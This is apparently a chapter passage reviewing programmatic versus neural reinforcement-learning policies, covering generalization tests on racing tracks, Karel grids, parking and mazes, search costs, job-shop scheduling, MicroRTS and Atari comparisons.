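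Both measures also leave out things that affect how easily people can read a program. People find it harder to multiply two decimals than to compare them, but a processor does both about as easily. Replacing `s[2]` with `pole_angle` makes a program easier to understand but increases its size in bytes. Loops are also difficult to measure, because Kohler and colleagues' method would have to write out every round. Karel's staircase program fits on one line, but its unfolded version would grow with the height of the staircase.

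## Testing the policy outside its training conditions

A person can understand a policy completely and still not know how it will perform on a track or map that was not used in training. Performance in such conditions is called out-of-distribution generalization. The first papers on programmatic policies reported large gaps in scores and presented better generalization as a major advantage of programs over neural networks. In 2025, Rajabpour and colleagues reexamined three of the benchmarks and found that much of the advantage disappears when the networks get a different reward or fewer inputs.

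### New racetracks and blocked sensors

Verma and colleagues took programs and networks that had learned one racetrack and ran them on two others of comparable difficulty, without further training. Rewards are averages per time step.

| Learned on | New track | Network | Program: lap | Program: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | CG track 2 | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:40.57 | 110.18 |
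| CG-Speedway-1 | E-Road | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:51.59 | 98.21 |
| Aalborg | Alpine 2 | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:16.68 | 67.49 |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | crashed after 3,232 m | 3:19.77 | 57.69 |

The Aalborg program earned more reward on its two new tracks than the 54.91 it earned on Aalborg. The network's crashes on those two tracks are weaker evidence of poor transfer than they seem, because the tracks are hard for such networks even without transfer. In the PROPEL experiments of 2019, networks trained directly on Alpine 2 and Ruudskogen crashed in 92% and 68% of runs.

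In another test, Verma and colleagues blocked the sensors for engine speed (RPM) and track position (TrackPos) with a fixed probability during the race. A blocked sensor returns a null reading. They chose these two because the programs depend on them, which should have made the test harder for the programs. The table gives the distance driven before a crash, in meters:

| | CG-Speedway-1, 50% blocked | 90% blocked | Aalborg, 50% blocked | 90% blocked |
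|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 21 | 17 | 71 | 20 |
| Program | 1,976 | 200 | 1,477 | 287 |

The steering formula may explain the difference. Suppose a null reading counts as 0 and the car is 0.01 to one side of the centre line. The derivative term of the Aalborg program changes the steering by 49.98 × 0.01 = 0.50 when TrackPos drops out, and by the same amount in the other direction when the reading returns. The two jerks roughly cancel, so the car may wobble but stay on course. The network presumably never received null readings in training, so its response to them could be anything.

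Verma and colleagues report only one distance for each case, with no measure of spread, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Rajabpour and colleagues didn't repeat the sensor test, so this part of the original claim still stands. A fairer comparison would use a network trained with randomly blocked sensors.

### Karel programs on larger grids

Trivedi and colleagues ran LEAPS's programs on grids of 100 × 100 squares, after finding them on grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12. Each cell below gives the return on the small grid and then on the large one:

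| Task | LEAPS | Network, Karel's perceptions | Network, whole grid (DRL-FCN) | VIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → −0.20 | 0.02 → 0.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 0.97 → 0.01 | 0.69 → 0.10 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 0.40 → 0.40 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 0.28 → 0.01 | 0.30 → 0.03 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.46 → 0.02 | 0.51 → 0.04 |

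In their main text, Trivedi and colleagues report only StairClimber and Maze, where LEAPS kept its perfect score. They compare LEAPS with a different whole-grid network, which scored 0.00 on both tasks. That network can't accept a grid of another size, so they retrained it from scratch on the large one. Its scores therefore show that it failed to learn on a large grid, but they don't measure transfer. The DRL-FCN network in the appendix is a better test because it is presumably fully convolutional and accepts a grid of any size, and it did fail to transfer.

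The results on the other three tasks depend on how each program works. LEAPS's TopOff program repeats its main step three times because the bottom row of the small grid has three markers on average. Its Harvester program is a list of actions without a loop. On FourCorner the score stayed the same, but a typical program earned 0.25 by putting a marker in one corner, which requires little movement on a grid of any size.

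A program with a perfect score may work on only one grid size. In the editing study, one of the improved FourCorner programs moves the robot from corner to corner with `REPEAT R=9 r( move r)`. It scored 1.00 on the small grid, but on the large one it would put the markers nine squares apart. With `WHILE c( frontIsClear c) w( move w)` instead, the robot would walk to the wall on any grid.

Trivedi and colleagues also trained each method on a fraction of a task's starting configurations and tested it on unseen ones. On TopOff, LEAPS scored between 0.61 and 0.68 whether it trained on 75% of the configurations or 5%. On Harvester, a network that takes the whole grid as input scored 0.71 after training on half of them, 0.21 after a quarter and 0.04 after 5%. The re-examination doesn't address this test either, because its networks trained on every possible placement of the robot and the goal in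 three of the five tasks.

### Racing with a more cautious reward

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the racing programs manage new tracks because they drive slowly. They therefore trained new networks to be more careful, by changing one number, β, in the reward:

βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|.

As before, V is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the centre line. The original reward has β = 1 and the cautious one has β = 0.5. Every term in the reward is multiplied by V, so driving faster increases the reward only when β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d| is positive. If the car takes a bend at an angle of 0.3 radians (17 degrees), driving faster increases the original reward up to 0.66 from the centre line, but increases the cautious one only up to 0.18.

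The networks used the same 29 sensors and the same learning method, DDPG, as in 2018. Thirty trained on the easier track, G-Track-1 (CG-Speedway-1 in the 2018 paper), and 13 learned to complete it. Fifteen trained on Aalborg, and four learned to complete it. Only these 17 were tested on the new tracks. The last column shows how many of them finished.

| Track | NDPS program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward | Cautious networks that finished |
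|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | – |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 | 76% |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 | 69% |
| Aalborg | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | – |
| Alpine 2 (new) | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 | 100% |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 | 100% |

So a racing policy doesn't have to be a program to transfer. It is less clear whether slow driving explains the programs' success. The networks trained on Aalborg were faster than the program on all three of their tracks and still finished. The networks trained on G-Track-1 were slower than the program on all of theirs, yet about a quarter crashed on one new track and almost a third on the other. The choice of training track may matter more than average speed. As Rajabpour and colleagues point out, an agent that never has to slow down in training is unlikely to cope with sharp turns later, and Aalborg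 is the harder track.

Leaving out the 28 networks that failed in training is reasonable if the question is whether a working policy transfers. Anyone can spot a failed network on its training track and discard it, and NDPS also needs a teacher that can finish the track. But the resulting success rates don't account for how often training fails. Counting all the networks, only about 30% of those trained on the easier track and 27% of those trained on Aalborg could drive a given new track.

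The samples are also small. If only half of all working networks from Aalborg could transfer, a sample of four would still all succeed one time in sixteen. Rajabpour and colleagues report that the 2018 results come from three programs, all of which finished. If programs transferred only as often as the cautious networks did to G-Track-2, all three would still finish nearly half the time.

The experiment also lacks a control trained on the original reward with the same settings, which include a small penalty on large weights. The figures for that reward were copied from the 2018 paper, so some of the improvement could come from training details other than β. Rajabpour and colleagues predict that NDPS and PROPEL programs would stop transferring if the search optimized them better for the training track, but they didn't test this.

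### Karel with fewer inputs

Rajabpour and colleagues' small network, which takes Karel's perceptions and its own last action as input, scored 1.00 on StairClimber, Maze, TopOff and FourCorner, averaged over 30 training runs. It kept all four scores on the 100 × 100 grids. It did far better than LEAPS on TopOff and FourCorner.

The result is less surprising given how few different inputs the network can receive. Karel's perceptions amount to four yes-or-no readings, since `noMarkersPresent` is just the opposite of `markersPresent`, and there are five possible last actions, which gives 2⁴ × 5 = 80 combinations. A larger grid adds no new ones, so the network may have received all the inputs it gets there during training. A network that takes the whole grid as input would receive new inputs on a larger grid.

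Rajabpour and colleagues argue that sparse inputs help because a network with many inputs can learn to rely on ones that only happen to correlate with the right action. Programs can make this mistake too, as INTERPRETER's Pong program did when it followed the opponent's height instead of the ball's. Such mistakes are less likely when the programming language offers few inputs, but giving a network few inputs also makes them less likely.

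Sparse inputs can't be the whole explanation, because the LSTM network of Trivedi and colleagues had the same perceptions and its score on Maze still fell from 1.00 to 0.04. An LSTM has to learn what to remember, which makes it harder to train. The researchers gave the newer network its last action as an input, so it doesn't have to learn to remember it. Choosing that input builds in useful knowledge, much as a designer does when creating a policy language. The researchers also searched up to 216 combinations of training settings, but they picked the best by its return on the small grids, so the selection didn't directly favor transfer.

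The network failed on Harvester, where its score fell from 0.59 to 0.04. No policy could have scored much above 0.5 in that test, because it allowed 10,000 steps and the large grid has nearly 10,000 markers, each of which takes one action to reach and another to pick up. But 0.04 is far below that limit, and one remembered action is apparently not enough for this task. The program that Trivedi and colleagues wrote by hand for Harvester uses loops that run while there are markers and contains no distances, so it should work on a grid of any size.

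### Parking in a tighter space

The third benchmark is the parking task of Inala and colleagues, who reported that their state machine succeeded in every test run. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and tested them in tighter spaces, using the same distances as the original study. They compared them with 15 neural networks trained by DQN, which had done better than PPO and DDPG in preliminary runs. Each policy faced 100 starting positions in each setting:

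| | State machines: training | Test | Networks: training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of positions solved | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Share of policies that solved all 100 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

On average, both kinds of policy did badly in the tighter space. The state machines' performance dropped less, but mainly because most had barely learned the task.

The second row is more favorable to programs. As in the racing experiment, we can compare only the policies that work in training. Two of the 30 state machines solved every training position, and apparently the same two solved every test position. Six of the 15 networks solved every training position, but none of them solved every test position. If both kinds transferred equally well, a split this extreme would occur by chance about once in 28 times. This is the best evidence in the re-examination that programs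 have a real advantage, but it depends on two policies.

### Containing a good policy and finding it

In *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, a later version of the paper, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues give two conditions for out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization. The set of possible policies has to include one that generalizes, and the training method has to be able to find it. They argue that the languages in these benchmarks allow much the same policies as neural networks, so neither form has an inherent advantage. The cautious reward and sparse inputs help gradient descent find networks that generalize.

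The parking results fit this account. Both a decision tree that takes its last action as input and a recurrent network could express the back-and-forth maneuver, yet the researchers found no neural policy that reliably transferred. In Harvester, however, Karel's loops can express a solution that a network with memory of only one action apparently can't.

On this account, how well a policy transfers depends on whether its language or network can express a rule that still works in the new conditions, and whether training rewards that rule over a shortcut. On a 12 × 12 grid, for example, the shortcut of moving a fixed nine squares earns the same return as the rule of walking to the wall. Asking whether programs in general transfer better than networks is therefore of little use to a designer.

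### A maze that requires memory

Rajabpour and colleagues propose the sparse maze as a benchmark on which programs should have an advantage. In an ordinary Karel maze, the robot can reach the goal by following the wall on its right. The sparse maze has corridors two squares wide and fewer walls to follow, so the robot needs memory.

Their program, breadth-first search, came from 21 rounds of FunSearch, a system that repeatedly asks a language model for improved versions of a function and scores each one. The algorithm works like this:

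1. Put the starting square in a queue.
2. Take the first square from the queue. If it is the goal, stop and return the path that led there.
3. Otherwise, add each open neighbouring square that isn't yet on the list of visited squares to the end of the queue, and to that list.
4. Go back to step 2.

The algorithm reaches all squares one move away before any that are two moves away, so the first path it finds is a shortest one. It works on a maze of any size.

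The program scored 1.00 on both the 20 × 20 mazes it was developed on and new 100 × 100 mazes. A recurrent network trained with PPO scored 0.09 and 0.11, respectively. The network's scores are averages over 30 training runs, but the program comes from a single run of FunSearch.

This comparison has bigger problems than the single run. The printed program reads a complete map of the walls and the position of the goal, while the network apparently had only the local perceptions and its last action. The program needs the map because breadth-first search has to jump between distant squares, as Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge. It searches on the map, then turns the finished path into ordinary moves. In their Karel experiments, the same researchers had insisted on giving both kinds of policy the same observations.

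The network also failed on the small mazes, so its result shows a failure to learn rather than to transfer. The language model had surely seen breadth-first search many times, since finding a path through a maze is a textbook use of it. A fairer test would give the network the map as well, or make the program explore without one. Depth-first search would suit a walking robot better than breadth-first search, because it follows one path until it is stuck and then backtracks, using a stack to record the route.

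### Tests on other tasks

Neural policies can also be limited by what they can express. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) trains graph networks, which work on objects and the relations between them, on small planning problems and tests them on others. It attributes the failures more to representation and complexity than to reinforcement learning or deep learning. For instance, the networks can't compute shortest paths longer than a limit fixed before training, much as a Karel program with `REPEAT R=9` can't walk further than nine squares. A policy that always makes the same choice in the same state can also loop forever, so the tests record visited states and rule out returning to them, using the same kind of memory that the sparse maze requires.

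Grooten (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, trained a single neural network policy to race in the simulator Gran Turismo 7 and tested it on 100 vehicles left out of training. The policy gets no description of the vehicle, so it has to adapt as it drives. The paper reports that it generalized reliably, which is further evidence against the idea that networks only work in the conditions they were trained in. This result doesn't settle the dispute about TORCS, because those tests used the same car on different tracks.

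The Craftax experiments in *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* are closer to a maze that the agent has to explore by moving through it. The game generates a new world for every episode, and the policy observes only its surroundings, so it has to build its own maps of the nine floors. The best program, which coding agents revised over many rounds, reached the last floor in 50.49% of 2,048 new worlds.

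The paper also tests new goals. Coding agents wrote a "goal compiler", a Python function that turns a list of objectives, such as collecting six pieces of coal and then going down two floors, into a set of rules for the policy. They did this five separate times, using only short lists, and the compilers also worked on longer lists without further tuning. The code for surviving, navigating and crafting stayed the same, and the coding agents could read the game's source code while they worked. The test therefore covers new sequences of familiar tasks, but not a game with different rules.

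## Measuring what is lost in reward and scale

A network usually still collects more reward than a program on the track or map used for training. NDPS's laps, for instance, were 13% and 45% slower than its teacher's. Such a gap reflects both the writing of the policy as a program and any other differences between the two agents, such as what they observed and how long they trained.

### Making the comparison fair

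Both policies should have the same inputs and actions. A program that receives the ball's coordinates doesn't have to find the ball on the screen, as a network trained on images does.

They should also have the same training budget, including the teacher's. Kohler and colleagues report that INTERPRETER extracts a tree in a few minutes, using ten batches of 10,000 steps. Anybody who doesn't already have a trained network has to add the time it takes to train one, which is usually far longer.

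Repeated runs show how much results depend on chance only if researchers repeat the whole procedure. Kohler and colleagues ran INTERPRETER three to five times per experiment, but for the control tasks they took ready-made teachers from a public collection. The spread in the control-task results therefore presumably leaves out the variation from training the teacher.

Return is also hard to interpret without the size of the program. INTERPRETER can beat its teacher on Pong, Asterix and Space Invaders with as few as 16 nodes, but the Atari results given earlier required 64 nodes.

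### Why a program falls short

A program can earn less reward than a network because the language can't express a better policy, the size limit excludes one, or the search didn't find one.

Finding one better program in the same language, within the same size limit, is enough to show that the search caused the shortfall in return. On the Karel task DoorKey, most earlier searches stopped at a return of about 0.5, but *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* reports a program with a perfect return in the same language.

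Researchers can test the effect of the size limit by raising it and searching again. On the Atari games, trees with single-input tests never scored close to their teachers, even with many nodes, while INTERPRETER's trees, which can also test differences between inputs, often matched theirs. This looks like a limit of the language, though on Pong the smaller trees may just have been too small, since VIPER's 769-node tree earned a perfect score with single-input tests.

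Proving that the language is the cause takes an argument, such as the one about decision trees on the Karel staircase, because a longer search can't prove it. Without such an argument, the cause often remains unclear. For example, INTERPRETER's 64-node programs failed on the game Tennis and on two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2d. The reason could be the limit of 64 nodes, the restriction to simple differences, or the tree-building algorithm, which never revises an earlier test.

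### The cost of searching

The LLM-GS researchers say earlier methods needed tens of millions of program runs on Karel. Even their own comparison, which allows up to a million programs, can take 32 million episodes. A fast simulator can run that many, but a real robot would need about ten years at ten seconds per episode. Language models reduce the number of programs that have to be tested, but not nearly enough to make the search practical on real hardware.

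*Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces* points out that edits with no effect on a program's behavior waste runs and can also make hill climbing restart too early. If all the neighbors it tries behave exactly like the current program, none of them scores better, so the search starts again elsewhere, even if it was close to a good program.

Two-player games multiply the computation needed, because researchers usually find strategies by self-play. The search looks for a program that beats the current opponent, then for one that beats that program, and so on, and each step is a new search problem. Large maps make the search harder. *What can we Learn Even From the Weakest?* (2022) applied several versions of a tree search called UCT to the strategy game MicroRTS. On 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 maps, none of them found a program that beat the opponent within the time limit. The 2024 work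 on semantic spaces included maps of both sizes, and its programs were competitive with competition winners.

### Images as input

Almost all programmatic policies take named quantities as inputs. INTERPRETER's Atari programs, for example, never process the screen, because a separate tool reads the objects' positions from the game's memory. Even with named quantities, INTERPRETER ran out of memory when there were about 200 of them, unless it first removed the ones that never change.

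A robot with a camera needs an object detector, which is normally a neural network. The program that uses the detector's output is still readable, but nobody can read the network to find out why it placed an object where it did. A proof about the program holds only if the detector is accurate enough.

For simple graphics, the detector can be readable code too. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes how the coding agent Codex wrote game policies in Python without a neural network. The first version of its Breakout program read the game's memory and predicted where the ball would land. It scored 387, then kept returning the ball along the same path without hitting more bricks. Codex made the program vary its aim when it had gone too long without a reward, and after further fixes the program reached the maximum score of 864. Codex then replaced the memory readings with code that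 finds the paddle, ball and bricks by color, and this version also reached 864.

Color is enough in Breakout because the objects always look the same. Weng cannot imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs, with Python code alone. (The results come from a blog post and are Weng's own measurements.)

### Robots with many joints

Programs for continuous control can grow very large. VIPER's tree for half-cheetah had nearly 10,000 nodes. But INTERPRETER matched a different teacher on half-cheetah with no more than 64 nodes, so a robot with several joints doesn't always need a huge program. INTERPRETER failed on Hopper, which has only three motors to half-cheetah's six. Small errors probably reduce the reward more on Hopper and Walker2d, because an episode ends when either robot falls, which doesn't happen with half-cheetah.

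For Weng's Ant program, which controls a four-legged robot with eight motors, Codex first wrote a fairly short formula that swings the legs in sine waves. It scored 2,292, and steering corrections and more elaborate waves raised this to 3,162. The program passed 6,000, a typical score for a neural network, only after Codex added planning. At every step, the program simulates dozens of small variations on its next few movements and carries out the first action of the best one. A person can read this code but couldn't work out the next action by hand. The program also needs an accurate simulator of the robot while it runs.

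### A new language for each domain

Within Karel, LLM-GS needs only a short description of each new task. To use it on Minigrid, another set of grid puzzles, the researchers had to write a new language and new prompts. A neural network also needs some adjustment for a new domain, but nobody has to choose its policy's concepts in advance.

Coding agents may reduce this work. Weng used one prompt template for 57 Atari games and had Codex write the detectors and rules for each. The work then shifts to the agent, whose computation Weng's comparison with neural networks doesn't include.

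### Job-shop scheduling

Programs do well in job-shop scheduling, where Hu and colleagues tested their method ProRL. A job is a series of operations, each of which needs a particular machine for a known time, and the last operation should finish as early as possible. A ProRL program switches between five dispatching rules, the factories' rules of thumb for which job goes next:

- FIFO: the job that arrived first;
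- SPT: the job whose next operation is shortest;
- MOR: the job with the most operations left;
- LOR: the job with the fewest operations left;
- MWR: the job with the most processing time left.

Its conditions are weighted sums of five quantities between 0 and 1. AM is the share of machines that are available and AO the share of operations that are available. The other three measure imbalance as (largest − smallest) / largest, applied to the machines' loads (LD), the jobs' remaining times (JD) and the lengths of the remaining operations (ST). One of the programs reads:

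```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0
then MWR
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0
then LOR
else SPT
```

Suppose LD is 0.5, AO 0.2, JD 0.6 and ST 0.9. If 30% of the machines are available, the sums are −0.78 and −0.34, so the program uses SPT. If 80% are available, the sums are −1.20 and 0.49, so it switches to LOR.

ProRL searches for a program without a teacher. In each round, it makes ten random changes to the structure of the current program, tunes the weights of each version by Bayesian optimization, and keeps the best program. With the published settings, a round takes 200 to 300 complete schedules, so a budget of 10,000 allows about 30 to 50 rounds.

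The next table shows how much longer the schedules take than the best known ones, for four of the 16 sets of benchmark problems. The PPO network in the third column also chooses among the five rules.

| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | PPO network | ProRL | Best neural scheduler | CP-SAT solver, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 9.1% | 6.5% | 0.02% |
| 30 × 20 | 23.4% | 20.8% | 14.9% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
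| 50 × 15 | 18.2% | 16.9% | 9.3% | 10.6% | 3.8% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.9% |

The comparison with the PPO network is well matched, because both methods had the same inputs and actions, 10,000 episodes per problem and three random seeds. ProRL did better on all 16 sets, even when limited to 100 episodes, and its full training took 22 minutes on average, compared with 70 for PPO.

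But the PPO settings may have put the network at a disadvantage. The only reward comes at the end of the schedule, and PPO used a discount factor of 0.99. Scheduling 100 jobs on 20 machines takes 2,000 decisions, so at the first decision the final reward is multiplied by 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, which leaves about two billionths of its value. Hu and colleagues attribute PPO's weak results to the rarity of the reward, but the discount makes that problem much worse. The discount doesn't affect ProRL, because its search compares finished schedules.

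The best neural schedulers that build or improve schedules directly, without dispatching rules, beat ProRL on 13 of the 16 sets, according to figures that Hu and colleagues copied from the original papers. CP-SAT, a conventional solver, beat ProRL on every set except those with the largest problems.

ProRL also trains a separate program for each problem. Hu and colleagues don't test whether a program found for one problem works on another, which would matter in a factory with new jobs every day.

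They do prove a limit on what a small program loses. If the program has depth d, its value falls short of the optimum by at most

(L_V + L_Q) / (1 − γ) × cᵈ,

where the L's limit how sharply values change between similar states, and c, which is less than 1, is the factor by which each condition shrinks a region of states. The bound falls slowly at the depths in use. With five inputs, four conditions that each halve a different range reduce the diagonal of the region from 2.24 to 1.41, or by 37%. With a discount factor of 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ then multiplies the bound by 100. The optimum here is also only the best way of choosing between the five rules, so the bound says nothing about better schedules that the rules can't produce.

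### MicroRTS tournaments

Handwritten programs won the MicroRTS competitions of 2020 and 2021, and search methods then found programs that beat the winners. In *Choosing Well Your Opponents* (2023), the best of eight programs from separate runs of the self-play method 2L had an average winning rate of 76% against CoacAI, the 2020 winner, and 66% against Mayari, the 2021 winner. Bashir and colleagues wrote in November 2023 that programmatic policies had won the last three competitions.

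The neural network RAISocketAI won the 2023 competition. It learned by PPO and had extra training for particular maps, according to *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026).

*InnateCoder* has the best-matched comparison of training budgets. On one 16 × 16 map, the researchers trained 15 programs and 15 PPO networks for 300 million game steps each. The programs won more than 70% of their matches against the networks. They also trained in less than 36 hours on a single CPU, while the networks took about three days with a GPU. The programs had a head start, though, because a language model had supplied pieces of code. The networks used an earlier PPO design, so the result doesn't show that the programs would beat RAISocketAI on this map.

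### Survival in an artificial world

*Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) rebuilds an artificial-life experiment from 1991. Agents on a 100 × 100 grid eat plants, avoid carnivores and hide in trees. They learn during their lives and pass mutated copies of their policies to their offspring. A trial ends when every agent is dead or after 2,000 steps.

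The network has a single layer. The program is a list of two clauses, each with a fixed set of preferences for moving north, south, east or west. A clause applies to the degree

g = σ(w · x − τ),

where x is the vector of 28 inputs, w their weights and τ a threshold. The second clause gets only what the first leaves over. If the two values of g are 0.7 and 0.8, the clauses count for 0.70 and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

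The table gives the average number of steps until the population died out or the trial ended, over 4,000 trials for each version:

| | Program | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,277 | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,149 | 1,015 |
| Evolution only | 1,013 | 837 |

With both learning and evolution, the programs lasted 202 steps longer than the networks (95% confidence interval 180 to 223), so chance is not a plausible explanation. Both kinds of policy had the same inputs and starting conditions, and each needs only about 60 adjustable numbers to choose its actions. But the networks were a weak baseline. With evolution alone, they did worse than agents that moved at random, which lasted 864 steps. A network with a hidden layer would have been a better test.

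It is also debatable whether these policies count as programs. Each clause weights all 28 inputs, and both clauses usually affect the action. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo leave interpreting the policies to future work.

### Where networks are still ahead

Weng's Atari experiments give the broadest recent comparison. Codex worked without human help on each of the 57 games six times, three with images as input and three with the game's memory. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score. After a million steps, the median score was 0.32 from images and 0.26 from memory, both well above PPO. After 9.7 million steps, the medians were 0.81 from images and 0.59 from memory, while two versions of PPO had reached 0.88 and 0.92 at 10 million.

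PPO had overtaken the programs by then, though only narrowly with images. The median hides large differences between games. The programs did relatively well on Asterix, Bowling and Tennis, but PPO was far ahead on Atlantis, Video Pinball, Up'n Down, Assault, Road Runner and Star Gunner. Weng doesn't analyze the reasons, so it isn't clear whether better programs exist for these six games.

Three kinds of task therefore still seem to lack a competitive programmatic policy: some fast arcade games, tasks that require recognizing objects in photographs or ordinary video, and walking robots that can fall over, if the program has to be short and can't plan with a simulator. Seaquest with 180 inputs, which none of Kohler and colleagues' policies solved in 2025, may be another.

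Programs also do poorly in games that need long plans. In Montezuma's Revenge, which involves finding keys and avoiding traps across many rooms, Codex's best program scored 400 points by replaying a fixed sequence of 86 moves. It hardly reacts to what happens in the game, so Weng warns against treating it as a general policy.
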